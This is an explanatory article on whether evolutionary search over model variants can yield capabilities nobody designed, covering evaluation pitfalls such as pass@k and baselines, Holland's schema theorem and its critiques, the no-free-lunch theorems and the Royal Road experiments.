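# Whether population-based search over model variants can discover capabilities nobody designed

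## What the question asks and what would answer it

Population-based search methods improve a system by working on many versions of it at once. A program scores the versions, keeps those that do well, and makes new ones by altering or combining them. The idea comes from biological evolution, and its best-known form is the genetic algorithm. John Holland, who developed the theory of genetic algorithms, argued in the 1970s that scoring a few whole versions also tests the many smaller patterns inside them. Engineers have since used such searches on robot controllers, circuits and neural networks, including large language models.

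The people who run a search write the rules for scoring model variants and making new ones, but they do not write the variants that the search produces. Whether those variants can have abilities that nobody designed depends on what "nobody designed" means and on what the variants are compared with.

### The search cycle

A *variant* is one candidate version of the system, and the *fitness function* is the rule that scores each variant. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of scoring a legged robot by how far it walks before it falls.

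A toy example shows the whole cycle. Suppose the variants are strings of six binary digits and the fitness function counts the 1s. The starting population is 111000, 000111, 010000 and 000100, which score 3, 3, 1 and 1. Selection drops the two lowest-scoring variants. *Mutation* makes a random change to a single variant. For example, 111000 might become 111010, which scores 4, or 011000, which scores 2. *Recombination*, also called crossover, builds a new variant from parts of two or more others. If the program cuts 111000 and 000111 after the third digit and swaps the tails, it gets 111111, which scores 6, and 000000, which scores 0. The program scores the new variants, selects again, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

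Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, uses calculus to adjust one network in the direction that will reduce its error. Population-based search needs only a score, so it also works on things without a gradient, such as a wiring plan or a piece of source code.

| What varies | What one variant is | A typical mutation | A typical recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a network learns) | A copy of the network with slightly different numbers | Add random noise | Average two copies, or take some weights from each |
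| Architecture | A plan of layers, sizes and connections | Add, remove or resize a layer | Join parts of two plans |
| Merge recipe | Instructions for blending trained models into one | Change a proportion or swap a layer | Take some settings from each of two recipes |
| Learning rule | The formula by which a network changes its weights in training | Change one term | Splice two formulas |
| Code | A program, or the instructions and tools around a language model | Edit a few lines, often at a language model's suggestion | Have a language model combine two programs |

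Not every method uses every part of the cycle. Evolution strategies, for instance, test many noisy copies of one set of weights and then shift those weights towards the copies that scored well, without crossing two parents. Some simulations have no explicit fitness function. Lehman and colleagues explain that digital organisms can instead compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves survive.

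### Three meanings of "nobody designed"

An ability is *untargeted* if the fitness function did not reward it. It is *unanticipated* if the builders did not expect it, whether or not they rewarded it. It is *new* if no starting variant shows it, even when given many attempts. These meanings are easy to confuse, so here is an invented case that shows how they differ.

A team has two language models. Parent A is good at turning a word problem into equations but bad at solving them. Parent B solves equations well but usually misreads the text. The team searches over ways of blending the two models' weights, using a fitness function that counts correct answers on a set of word problems. One child solves a problem about two water tanks that each parent got wrong in its only attempt. This surprises the team, which had expected a blend to perform somewhere between its parents.

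The child's ability is unanticipated but targeted, since the fitness function rewarded exactly this kind of answer. Whether it is new depends on a test the team has not yet run. Suppose they give parent A the tank problem a hundred times, and A gets it right twice. Then the ability was *latent*, meaning that A already had it but rarely showed it, and the search made it reliable.

Different details would change the verdict. If both parents had failed a hundred thousand times, the ability would be new by any practical standard, but still targeted. If the child could also spot mistakes in a pupil's working, which no problem in the set required, that ability would be untargeted, but not new if A already had it. A team that had chosen A and B because their strengths fit together would have had no reason to be surprised.

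"Untargeted" has to refer to the fitness function as the builders wrote it, because what they wrote often differs from what they meant. When a robot scores well by an absurd method, the builders did not anticipate the behavior, but the fitness function rewarded it. Untargeted abilities can still arise from targeted ones. Biologists use the word *exaptation* for a structure that evolved for one function and later took on another. Lehman and colleagues cite the theory that feathers first helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature and only later served for flight.

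"Unanticipated" has a different weakness. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it depends on the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn that hindsight bias makes results look more predictable than they were. It would help with both problems if the builders wrote down their predictions before the run. Surprise would still depend partly on the builders, and a less experienced team will be surprised more often.

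### Why one failure is weak evidence

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The standard way to allow for this is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in common use. Sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

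pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k answers that contain only wrong ones. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the draws with at least one right answer. For a whole test set, the evaluator averages this over the problems.

Parent A gave 100 answers, of which 2 were correct. For k = 1 the fraction is 98/100, so pass@1 is 0.02. For k = 10 it reduces to (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. For k = 50, pass@50 is about 0.75. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler estimate of pass@10, which puts the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.02)^10, is biased. It gives about 0.18 here.

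A parent with a true 2% chance of success will fail a single attempt 98 times in 100, and ten in a row about 82 times in 100. Rarer abilities are even easier to miss. Chen and colleagues print one programming problem that their model solves with probability 0.005 per sample. At that rate, a hundred attempts would all fail about six times in ten.

Even if a model fails every attempt, its true success rate may be above zero. After K failures in K attempts, the 95% upper bound on that rate is roughly 3/K, a rule of thumb that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. After 128 straight failures, the bound is about 0.023, or one success in 43 attempts.

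This matters especially for search, because a search makes many attempts. Suppose it scores 1,000 variants, each with the same 0.005 chance of solving some problem as the starting model. The chance that at least one variant solves it is more than 99%, even though none is better than the starting model. Comparing that lucky variant with a single attempt by the starting model would make it look as if the search had discovered a new capability.

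More attempts with the same prompt may not be enough either. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, having an ability, from *performance*, using it in a given situation. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bilingual person who converses in one language unless the other is needed. They apply the distinction to generative models, calling a capability hidden when intervening on the model's internal representations produces the right output but ordinary prompting does not. A fair test of parent A would therefore try several ways of asking.

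### How many attempts are enough

A model needs more than a nonzero chance of producing the right text to count as having a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It has some chance of producing any text. If that were enough, this model would already have every ability that text can demonstrate, and no search could find a new one.

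*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to pass@k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any problem with a nonzero success rate. It gives the example of a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 possible values. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 tries about 97% of the time. The paper proposes an alternative, Cover@τ, which is the fraction of problems that a model gets right on at least a share τ of its attempts. With τ at 0.2, parent A gets no credit for the tank problem.

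Researchers disagree about how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability, and parent A's success rate on the tank problem, 0.02, falls between two of their thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach when the chance of success in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. By that definition, the tank problem is within A's reach. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.023, the bound they get from 128 straight failures. By their definition, A lacks the ability, and a child that solves the problem most of the time has gained it.

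This stems from a disagreement about what counts as new. Suppose parent A sets up the equations correctly in 80% of attempts and then solves them in 2.5% of those, which gives the overall 2%. A child that kept A's 80% and gained parent B's 90% solving rate would succeed 72% of the time, if the two steps are independent. Wang and colleagues give a longer example, in which five independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.3 all succeed about 0.24% of the time, so 128 attempts will usually produce no success. If each step's probability rises to 0.7, all five succeed about 17% of the time.

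Their subject is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but the arithmetic holds for any process that improves the steps. They regard the result as a new capability because the whole task was out of practical reach before. They also describe the view of other researchers that such training only brings out abilities the model already had. Both sides can accept every number, so the arithmetic does not settle the disagreement. A reader can reasonably ask how many attempts the starting model had. Two successes in a hundred attempts are enough to call parent A's ability latent, but none in a hundred would leave the question open.

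### A higher score is not yet a capability

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". One success is not enough to show a capability. In one of their examples, the user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Memorised answers are a subtler version of the same problem, because they can produce a long run of successes.

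A test score is also flawed because it averages over many problems. Suppose a search raises a model's score from 50% to 60%. The chance of success may have risen from 50% to 60% on every problem, in which case the model solves nothing that it could not solve before. Or a tenth of the problems may have gone from never solved to always solved. Only the second outcome could involve a new capability, but the score is the same in both. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a score is evidence for an inference about ability, and that without a stated theory of the ability, it is unclear which ability has improved.

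Selection also inflates scores. If 1,000 variants each have an even chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test, most will score near 50, but the best will typically score around 66 by luck alone. The winner's score is therefore weak evidence of ability until it is retested on new problems.

### The comparisons that a claim of discovery needs

The claim that search discovered a capability has two parts, which need different comparisons to test. The first is that the starting variants lacked the capability, and the second is that the search deserves the credit for finding it.

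The basic check for the starting variants is to sample the original model many times and compare it with the child at the same k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a version of this for reinforcement learning, pass@256 after training minus pass@256 before it, and requires reading it together with pass@1. The same subtraction works for a search. The comparison needs a large k because a base model can overtake its trained descendant when k is large, a pattern Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues discuss in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026).

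If the child has several parents, it must also beat their combined abilities. At a minimum, it must solve a problem that none of them solves. A child that solves only problems at least one parent already solves may be useful, but it has no new abilities. A stricter test compares the child with its parents working together. In the tank example, someone could give A's equations to B and get the answer without any search.

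The first test of whether the population-based search was responsible for a result is a *random-search baseline*, which draws variants from the same space without inheritance, uses the same number of evaluations, and keeps the best. If one merge recipe in 2,000 works, then 10,000 random recipes will include a working one more than 99% of the time, and the population-based search was unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes the equivalent for programs, which is to sample them independently from a language model and pick the best.

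When a language model writes the variants, two searches can run the same number of evaluations on unequal budgets, since one proposal may use far more text than another. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore argues for matching the number of tokens. Comparing searches at a single budget may also mislead, and Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, propose reporting results across a grid that varies the number of searches and the length of each.

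The remaining comparisons each remove one part of the search. One run drops recombination and relies on mutation alone. If it does as well as the full search, combining parents did not produce the ability, though the ability may still be new. Another run keeps inheritance and mutation but chooses parents without regard to their scores, and picks out the best variant only at the end. This differs from random search because each variant still descends from an earlier one, so small changes can accumulate. If this run does as well as the full search, choosing parents by score did not help.

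## The claim that a population tests many building blocks at once

Holland argued in 1975 that scoring a few whole variants also tests the patterns inside them. Selection then makes the good patterns more common, and recombination brings them together. This gives a theoretical reason to expect population-based search to beat random search. If the argument is right, a search could assemble combinations that nobody planned, without trying them one by one. Holland worked it out for variants written as binary strings, and most later theory covers only that case.

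### Schemata

A *schema* (plural schemata) is a pattern that fixes some positions of a string and leaves the rest free. An asterisk marks each free position, so `11****` covers the 16 binary strings of length 6 that begin with two 1s. The schema `1**0*1` covers the eight strings that have a 1 in the first position, a 0 in the fourth and a 1 in the last.

The *order* of a schema is its number of fixed positions, which is 2 for `11****` and 3 for `1**0*1`. Its *defining length* is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, which is 1 for `11****` and 5 for `1**0*1`. Its fitness is the average score of the strings in the current population that match it.

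*An overview of schema theory* (White, 2018) gives an example from route planning. If each variant is a tour of 100 cities, a schema is a partial route such as Chicago to Indianapolis to Columbus. The length of the whole tour is evidence about every partial route in it.

### The schema theorem

Holland's schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many copies of a schema the next generation will contain. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) derives the bound one operation at a time. Let m(H, t) be the number of strings in generation t that match schema H, f(H, t) their average score, and f̄(t) the average score of the whole population.

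In Holland's version, the program first copies each string in proportion to its score, so a string that scores 20% above average gets an expected 1.2 copies. Adding this up over all the strings that match H gives an expected m(H, t) × f(H, t)/f̄(t) copies.

The next step is one-point crossover, which happens with probability pc and cuts the string at a single random place. A string of length L has L − 1 places to cut, and δ(H) of them, the defining length of H, lie between the first and last fixed positions of H. A cut anywhere else leaves the schema whole in one of the children. Under the pessimistic assumption that a cut inside the schema always destroys it, a copy survives with probability at least 1 − pc × δ(H)/(L − 1).

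Mutation flips each digit with probability pm. The schema survives only if none of its o(H) fixed digits flips, where o(H) is the order, and the probability of that is (1 − pm)^o(H). Multiplying the three factors gives the theorem:

E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H, t)/f̄(t) × [1 − pc × δ(H)/(L − 1)] × (1 − pm)^o(H)

In an example with strings of length 6, a crossover rate of 0.7 and no mutation, the patterns `11****` and `1**0*1` both score 20% above average. Only one of the five possible cuts can split `11****`, so its survival factor is 1 − 0.7 × 1/5 = 0.86, and its growth factor is at least 1.2 × 0.86 = 1.03. All five cuts can split `1**0*1`, so its survival factor is 1 − 0.7 × 5/5 = 0.30, and its growth factor is at least 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.36.

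If the number of strings matching `11****` kept growing by a factor of 1.03 per generation, it would double in about 22 generations. Textbooks mean this kind of growth when they say that short, low-order schemata with above-average scores receive exponentially increasing trials.

### Implicit parallelism and the N³ estimate

A string of length L belongs to 2^L schemata, because each position can either keep its digit or become an asterisk. The string 111000 from the toy population in the previous section belongs to 64, including `111***`, `1****0` and the schema made only of asterisks. The four strings in that population belong to 208 of the 3^6 = 729 schemata for strings of length 6, so four evaluations produce some evidence about 208 schemata. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) recounts that Holland named this effect intrinsic parallelism and later renamed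 it *implicit parallelism*.

The evidence is thin because only 40 of the 208 schemata match more than one of the four strings. For the other 168, the average score is a single string's score. A useful count should include only schemata that enough strings match.

Whitley gives such a count, based on work by Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette. He counts a schema as sampled if at least eight strings in the population match it. In a random population of N strings, about N/2^k match any given schema of order k, so the highest order with eight matches is k = log2(N/8). For N = 64, that is order 3. A string of length 64 has 41,664 ways to choose three positions and eight ways to fill them, which makes 333,312 schemata. This is more than 64³, or 262,144. The number of schemata of the highest sampled order also exceeds N³ for any string length of at least 64 and any N between 2^6 and 2^20.

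Holland's estimate also ties the population size to the schemata he counted. *Implicit parallelism in genetic algorithms* (1993) reports it as a lower bound of order N³/(c√k) for a population of N = c × 2^k strings, where c is a small integer. Here k appears to be the order of the schemata, since *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives the result for schemata of order k and length 2k.

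On that reading, the cube is easy to reconstruct. There are about 4^k/√(πk) ways to choose k positions from a stretch of 2k and 2^k ways to fill them, which gives about 8^k/√(πk) combinations. Since N grows as 2^k, 8^k grows as N³.

The count depends on the population size. *Implicit parallelism in genetic algorithms* extends the bound to populations of 2^(βk) strings for any positive β, with Holland's result as the case β = 1. Whitley, crediting Michael Vose, points out that strings of length L have only 3^L schemata, so a population of 3^L strings could process at most one schema per string.

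*Cognitive Constructivism* quotes Schaffer, who in 1987 called implicit parallelism the "only known example of combinatorial explosion working to advantage instead of disadvantage." But Whitley points out that the estimate shows only that as many as N³ schemata may be well represented in a random starting population. It does not account for how selection and crossover then change that population.

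### The bandit argument

Even if a search can provide information about many schemata, its trials must still be divided among them. Holland modelled this choice as a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown average rates. A player needs some pulls to find the better arm, but every pull of the worse one costs money. Holland concluded that the number of pulls given to the arm that looks better should grow exponentially relative to the number given to the other.

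He then treated competing schemata, such as `1*****` and `0*****`, as the arms. By the schema theorem, short schemata whose fitness stays above average gain copies exponentially. Genetic algorithms therefore seemed to divide their trials almost optimally, even though nobody had programmed them to track any schemata.

### The building block hypothesis

The schema theorem is about patterns that the population already contains, while the *building block hypothesis* is about how better patterns arise. A building block is a short schema that has few fixed positions and whose members score above average. According to the hypothesis, good genetic algorithms find better solutions by joining building blocks into larger ones, and then joining those.

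White notes that the theorem does not directly support this, because it does not cover how building blocks combine into a final solution. In the derivation above, crossover only destroys schemata.

The hypothesis gained acceptance partly because the algorithms worked. According to *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis*, Holland's students began running them in 1970 and found that they typically outperformed random search. Holland and his students naturally turned to his theory for an explanation, and simplified it into the building block hypothesis. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) argues that researchers then treated the hypothesis as an assumption, although none of Holland's analyses fully supported it.

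### A bound for one generation

The schema theorem gives a lower bound on a schema's growth, and the actual growth can be much higher. Suppose all 64 strings of length 6 are equally common, only matching `1**0*1` raises a string's score, and the crossover rate and advantage are still 0.7 and 20%. In a large population, the schema's share would rise from 12.5% to 14.3% in one generation. That is a growth factor of 1.14, compared with the theorem's lower bound of 0.36. For `11****` under the same assumptions, the growth factor is 1.19 and the lower bound is 1.03.

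The gap comes from the pessimistic assumption about crossover. When a cut splits a copy of `1**0*1`, the other parent often supplies the missing digits. Two parents that each have only part of the pattern can also produce a complete copy. Whitley warns that using the bound to predict a schema's share over many generations would often give useless or misleading results.

Exact equations overcome this objection. Whitley describes one that counts every gain and loss for every string, but it has more terms than there are strings, so it is practical only for strings up to a length of about 15. White considers the criticism largely resolved by later versions of the theorem, which replace the inequality with an equality or allow predictions over several generations.

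A schema's average score can also change quickly, because it depends on which strings are in the population. Suppose strings that begin 11 score 10, strings that begin 10 score 0, and strings that begin 0 score 6. In a random population, `1*****` averages 5 and `0*****` averages 6. Selection alone shrinks the share of `1*****` by 9%. It also removes every string that begins 10, so the surviving members of `1*****` all score 10. In the next generation, selection increases the schema's share by 28%.

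Grefenstette and Baker made this objection in 1989. As Whitley summarises it, the average over all the strings that match a schema is relevant only for the first generation or two. After that, the population is no longer a random sample.

The theorem still holds, because f(H, t) is the average in the current population. White uses the name "static building block hypothesis" for the stronger claim that a genetic algorithm will converge on whichever competing schema has the best average over all possible strings. He considers this claim far too strong, and it fails in the example, where it wrongly predicts convergence on `0*****`. He thinks the ordinary building block hypothesis is vague enough that some interpretations of it may be true, but this is a weak defence because such a vague hypothesis is also hard to test.

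### Many averages from few scores

A population of 64 strings gives the program only 64 scores, although the N³ estimate suggests that it runs about 262,000 experiments at once. The program computes every schema's average from those 64 scores, and the averages overlap. For example, the averages of `10****` and `11****`, together with the number of strings that match each, determine the average of `1*****`.

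Wright, Vose and Rowe conclude in *Implicit Parallelism* that the idea of extra processing power from schemata is a mistake. They do prove a form of parallelism that applies to all schemata, but only for crossover and mutation. The way those two operations change the shares of a set of competing schemata depends only on the current shares of that set, not on the rest of each string.

One of their examples uses strings of two digits, where the first can be 0, 1 or 2 and the second can be 0 or 1. Mutation leaves a string unchanged with probability 0.9 and turns it into each of the other five strings with probability 0.02. The first digit therefore stays the same with probability 0.92 and changes to each of the other two values with probability 0.04. If the first digits 0, 1 and 2 start with population shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their expected shares after mutation are 0.304, 0.304 and 0.392,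 whatever the second digits are.

Selection breaks this rule unless all members of a schema score the same. In the example with scores of 10, 0 and 6, the second-generation growth of `1*****` depends on how many of its members start with `11`. Predicting growth over several generations requires tracking the frequency of every string.

Holland's idea can still be useful even if the estimates for different schemata are not independent. A survey of 1,000 people can give averages by age, region and income, even though all three come from the same answers. Similarly, a population can provide rough evidence about many schemata at once. But the amount of evidence does not grow with the number of schemata we count, so the N³ figure does not measure how much faster a genetic algorithm should be than another method.

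### Whether short schemata have an advantage

The schema theorem seems to favour short schemata because crossover is less likely to cut them. But crossover can also create schemata, and greater length can make that more likely.

Suppose half of a large population begins with 1 and ends with 0, the other half begins with 0 and ends with 1, and all the strings score the same. No string matches `1****1` yet. Every possible cut falls between the two ends, so with a crossover rate of 0.7, 17.5% of the next generation will match it. Now suppose half the strings begin with 10 and half with 01. Only one cut in five can produce `11****`, so only 3.5% of the next generation will match that schema. Crossover is five times as likely to assemble the longer schema because more cuts fall between its fixed bits, which also makes it easier to break.

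Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, in *Schemata as Building Blocks*, derive an exact equation that includes both the copies of a schema that crossover destroys and those it creates. For each possible cut, the equation compares the share of selected strings that contain the whole schema with the share that contain its left part multiplied by the share that contain its right part. This product is how often two randomly chosen parents would supply the two pieces. When the product is larger, crossover creates more copies than it destroys, and long schemata then gain more from crossover than short ones. They conclude that there is no general preference for short, low-order schemata.

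Their equation preserves part of Holland's picture, in that crossover builds each schema from smaller ones, and builds those from smaller ones still. But it does so whether or not the result scores well. In one of their examples, 11 and 00 score 1, while 01 and 10 score 0. If the two digits are at opposite ends of the string and crossover always happens, the population settles into a state where half its members score 0, because crossover breaks up the good pairs as fast as selection multiplies them.

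Thornton (1999), in *The Building Block Fallacy*, finds a different problem. The theorem favours short schemata whose scores depend little on the rest of the string. But under the building block hypothesis, the schemata that matter grow longer as they combine, and, as Thornton reads it, their values depend on one another.

Thornton's example has strings of 100 digits, an average score of 100 and a maximum of 120. With crossover at every mating, even a schema that scores 120 is guaranteed to grow only if its defining length is below about a sixth of the string. Thornton assumes that the defining length at least doubles each time two blocks combine. A block that starts with a defining length of 1 reaches 16 after four combinations and 32 after five, and at 32 its guaranteed growth factor is only about 0.81.

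He also argues that only a negligible fraction of schemata are short enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold. That is true, but about 190 billion schemata still have a defining length below 20, his limit, and no practical population could sample them all.

The conflict over length is less severe than it looks, because the growth factor is only a lower bound. Crossover can't break up a schema that both parents carry. If half the population already matches the block of length 32, Whitley's more exact version of the bound gives a growth factor of 1.04. Long blocks have the most difficulty early on, while they are still rare.

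Thornton's point about interaction depends on the problem. When the score is the number of 1s, `111***` and `***111` contribute independently, but recombination joins them in a single step, so the hypothesis does not require interaction. When a string describes a mechanism or a program, however, a part that works well in one parent may be useless in another. Thornton expects the low-interaction assumption to fail in these cases, which include many of the systems where people hope to find new capabilities.

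### What the slot machine leaves out

In *Bandit problems and the exploration/exploitation tradeoff*, Macready and Wolpert (1998) studied the two-armed bandit with payoffs that follow a bell curve. They worked out the best strategy for one and two pulls and identified conditions in which a greedy strategy is optimal. They also corrected an earlier published claim that genetic algorithms are optimal for this problem.

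Günter Rudolph found another weakness by comparing strategies that fix the number of test pulls in advance with strategies that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. He proved that stopping early can perform up to four times better than the best comparable fixed strategy. His work also partly supports evolutionary search, because one form of selection, in which neighbours in a spatially arranged population compete in pairs, behaves like the early-stopping strategy if the population is the right size. Evolutionary search can therefore allocate trials well, but this depends on the selection rule and the population size and does not follow from the schema theorem.

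The comparison with a slot machine is also inexact. A player pulls one arm at a time, but scoring one string of length 6 tests 64 schemata together, and their payoffs shift as the population changes. The player also wants to lose as little as possible over all the pulls, while someone looking for a new capability needs only one variant that has it and can accept poor scores from the rest.

### What offspring have to inherit

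None of this explains why the search should find anything better than what it already has. In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg gives an example where the search does not. One string, the needle, has a high score, and all the others have the same low score. Once the needle is in the population, short schemata that match it score above average and gain copies, as the theorem predicts. But recombining the needle with other strings mostly produces low-scoring strings.

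Altenberg also draws on a result from evolutionary biology that George Price published in 1970. Price's equation separates the effect of selection from everything else that happens in reproduction. For offspring with a single parent, it reads:

average offspring trait after selection = average offspring trait without selection + covariance between parents' relative fitness and offspring trait

The trait can be anything measurable. Altenberg chooses whether an offspring scores above some high threshold, because a search succeeds through its best offspring.

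Suppose there are four parents, and selection gives them 2, 1, 1 and 0 offspring. The chance that an offspring passes the threshold is 0.10 for the first parent and 0.02 for each of the others. Without selection, the average chance would be 0.04. With selection, it is (2 × 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 0.06. The difference, 0.02, is the covariance between a parent's number of offspring and the chance that each one passes. If the first parent had left no offspring, selection would have cut the average to 0.02.

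Altenberg then compares the result with random search. If a randomly drawn variant passes the threshold with probability 0.05, the search in the example does better only because of selection. In the control runs described in the previous section, the random-search baseline measures the 0.05, and one generation from parents chosen without regard to score measures the 0.04.

The covariance has to involve the chance of exceptional offspring. Altenberg shows that an ordinary correlation between the scores of parents and offspring can mislead. If every child scores exactly halfway between its parents, the correlation is perfect, but no child beats the best member of the first generation. In another example, the correlation is zero, yet the search does very well because a constant fraction of offspring beat their parents, however high the parents score.

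When Altenberg applies the equation to recombination, schemata reappear in complementary pairs that together cover the whole string, such as `111***` and `***111`. Recombination helps when paired schemata that score well separately tend to produce exceptional offspring when joined. This gives the building block hypothesis a testable condition for a given problem and crossover method. The analysis also reduces the number of relevant schemata. For strings of length 6, one-point crossover involves only 124, while a method that picks each digit from either parent at random could involve up to 665.

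### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Whether such a correlation exists depends on the problem. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well on average across every possible fitness function. The theorems assume that the set of variants is finite and that no method scores the same variant twice.

If three variants can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible fitness functions. Any method that scores two different variants will find a 1 under six of them. Using the first score to choose the second variant doesn't help, because the first score gives no information about the others. A genetic algorithm that scores the same variant twice will find a 1 under only four.

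Some methods can still be better than others on a particular problem. Averaging over every function gives most of the weight to functions in which similar variants have unrelated scores, and engineers seldom work on problems like that. In the toy example from the previous section, recombination reached the best string in one step, while a random draw has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it.

The theorems do rule out a general argument that genetic algorithms beat random search on every problem. The schema theorem holds for every fitness function, including those where no method can do better than chance, so it cannot explain why a search succeeds. The explanation has to include something about the problem, such as a tendency for parts that score well in one variant to score well in others.

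### The remaining case for unplanned combinations

Recombination can still make a rare combination common. Suppose an ability needs three parts, each present in 1% of variants. If recombination mixes the parts at random, about one variant in a million will have all three. If selection raises the share of each part to 50%, about one in eight will. The builders don't need to know what the parts are or that they fit together.

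This works only if each part improves the score on its own. Otherwise selection does not make the parts more common, and the search depends on the one-in-a-million variant appearing by chance. The parts must also still work after they move into a different variant. The schema theorem does not guarantee either condition.

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) makes a similar argument about text. It models crossover as joining the beginning of one output to the rest of another, with both outputs sampled independently from a language model. The probability of a combination is then the product of the probabilities of its two parts. If a model often writes a good first half and often writes a good second half, but almost never writes both in the same answer, crossover can produce that combination much more often than further sampling can. The calculation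 assumes fixed cutting points, and crossover can also join halves that make no sense together.

In theory, the search can also spread features it wasn't selecting for. A schema's average score includes the effects of everything else in the strings that carry it, so a pattern that doesn't affect the score can spread because it happens to sit in successful variants. This effect is called hitchhiking. If the pattern later proves useful for something else, the search will have preserved an untargeted ability. But hitchhiking spreads harmful patterns just as readily, and it can displace useful ones before recombination can combine them.

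Experiments are needed to show how much recombination helps when each building block is useful on its own. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared an idealised genetic algorithm with a simple hill-climber on the Royal Road functions, in which each completed block raises the score.

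## Test problems built to show what recombination gains

When a search succeeds on a real problem, researchers cannot easily tell whether recombination brought the useful parts together, because nobody has a list of those parts. They have therefore built artificial problems whose parts they know in advance, and counted how many evaluations different methods need to assemble the parts.

### The Royal Road functions

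The best known of these problems are the Royal Road functions, which Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed in the early 1990s. The simplest, R1, scores strings of 64 binary digits by dividing them into eight blocks of eight neighbouring digits. A block adds 8 points if all its digits are 1s and nothing otherwise, even if seven of them are 1s. A string with two complete blocks therefore scores 16, and a string of all 1s scores the maximum, 64.

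If the building block hypothesis is right, R1 should be easy for a genetic algorithm, since each block scores well on its own and keeps its value when combined with others. The designers also expected hill climbing to do badly, because after completing one block it must get up to eight more digits right before the score rises again.

Both expectations were wrong. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report that a genetic algorithm with one-point crossover needed 61,334 evaluations to find the best string, averaged over 200 runs. Random-mutation hill climbing needed 6,179. It works on a single string, repeatedly flipping one randomly chosen digit and keeping the result unless the score falls.

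Two other hill climbers never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. They move only when a flip raises the score, and on R1 most flips leave the score unchanged. The random-mutation climber also accepts neutral changes, so it can keep changing the string until it happens to complete a block.

The hill climber, which has inheritance and mutation but no population or recombination, was ten times faster than the genetic algorithm. A random-search baseline would have hidden this. Drawing whole strings at random would take about 1.8 × 10^19 evaluations on average, so the genetic algorithm looks very fast by comparison.

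### Hitchhiking

Mitchell and her co-authors blame much of the slowness on hitchhiking, in which useless digits spread along with useful ones. Suppose one string completes the third block early, while most of the population still scores 0. Selection copies that string many times, and every copy carries the same digits in the other 56 positions, including the 0s. Crossover seldom separates the third block from the 0s beside it, so those 0s spread too.

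After some generations, nearly every string may have a 0 at a given position in the fourth block, even in a population of hundreds. Crossover cannot supply a 1 that neither parent has, so the 1 has to come from a mutation.

### How fast recombination could be

Mitchell and colleagues calculated how long the hill climber should take. A single block of eight digits needs 301.2 evaluations on average, slightly more than 2^8 = 256. Until the first block is complete, every flip lands in an unfinished block. After that, one flip in eight lands in the finished block and is wasted, so the second block takes 8/7 times as long. The last block takes eight times as long, because only one flip in eight lands in it. The total is

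301.2 × (8/8 + 8/7 + 8/6 + … + 8/1) ≈ 6,549

which is close to the 6,179 they measured.

They then asked how fast a genetic algorithm would be if recombination worked perfectly. Their idealised version starts with the list of blocks and draws a random string at each step. Whenever a string contains a block that has not appeared before, the algorithm copies that block into a saved string.

With N blocks of K digits each, a random string contains a given block with probability p = 1/2^K. The probability that t draws have produced that block at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^t, and the probability that they have produced all N is [1 − (1 − p)^t]^N. The expected number of draws is then approximately

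2^K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For R1 this is 256 × 2.72, or about 696.

| Method on R1 | Evaluations to reach the best string |
|---|---|
| Random search | About 1.8 × 10^19, calculated |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334, measured |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179, measured; 6,549, calculated |
| Idealised genetic algorithm | About 696, calculated |

The idealised algorithm beats the hill climber by a factor of roughly N, the number of blocks, because a fresh random string tests all eight blocks, while flipping one digit gives a new sample of only one. This is a checkable form of implicit parallelism, and the gain here is far smaller than the cube of the population size.

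The idealised algorithm is random search that keeps every useful block it finds. This reduces the number of evaluations from 10^19 to under 700, but it requires a list of the blocks, which a real genetic algorithm never has. A real one receives only a total score for each string, so it cannot identify which digits contributed to that score.

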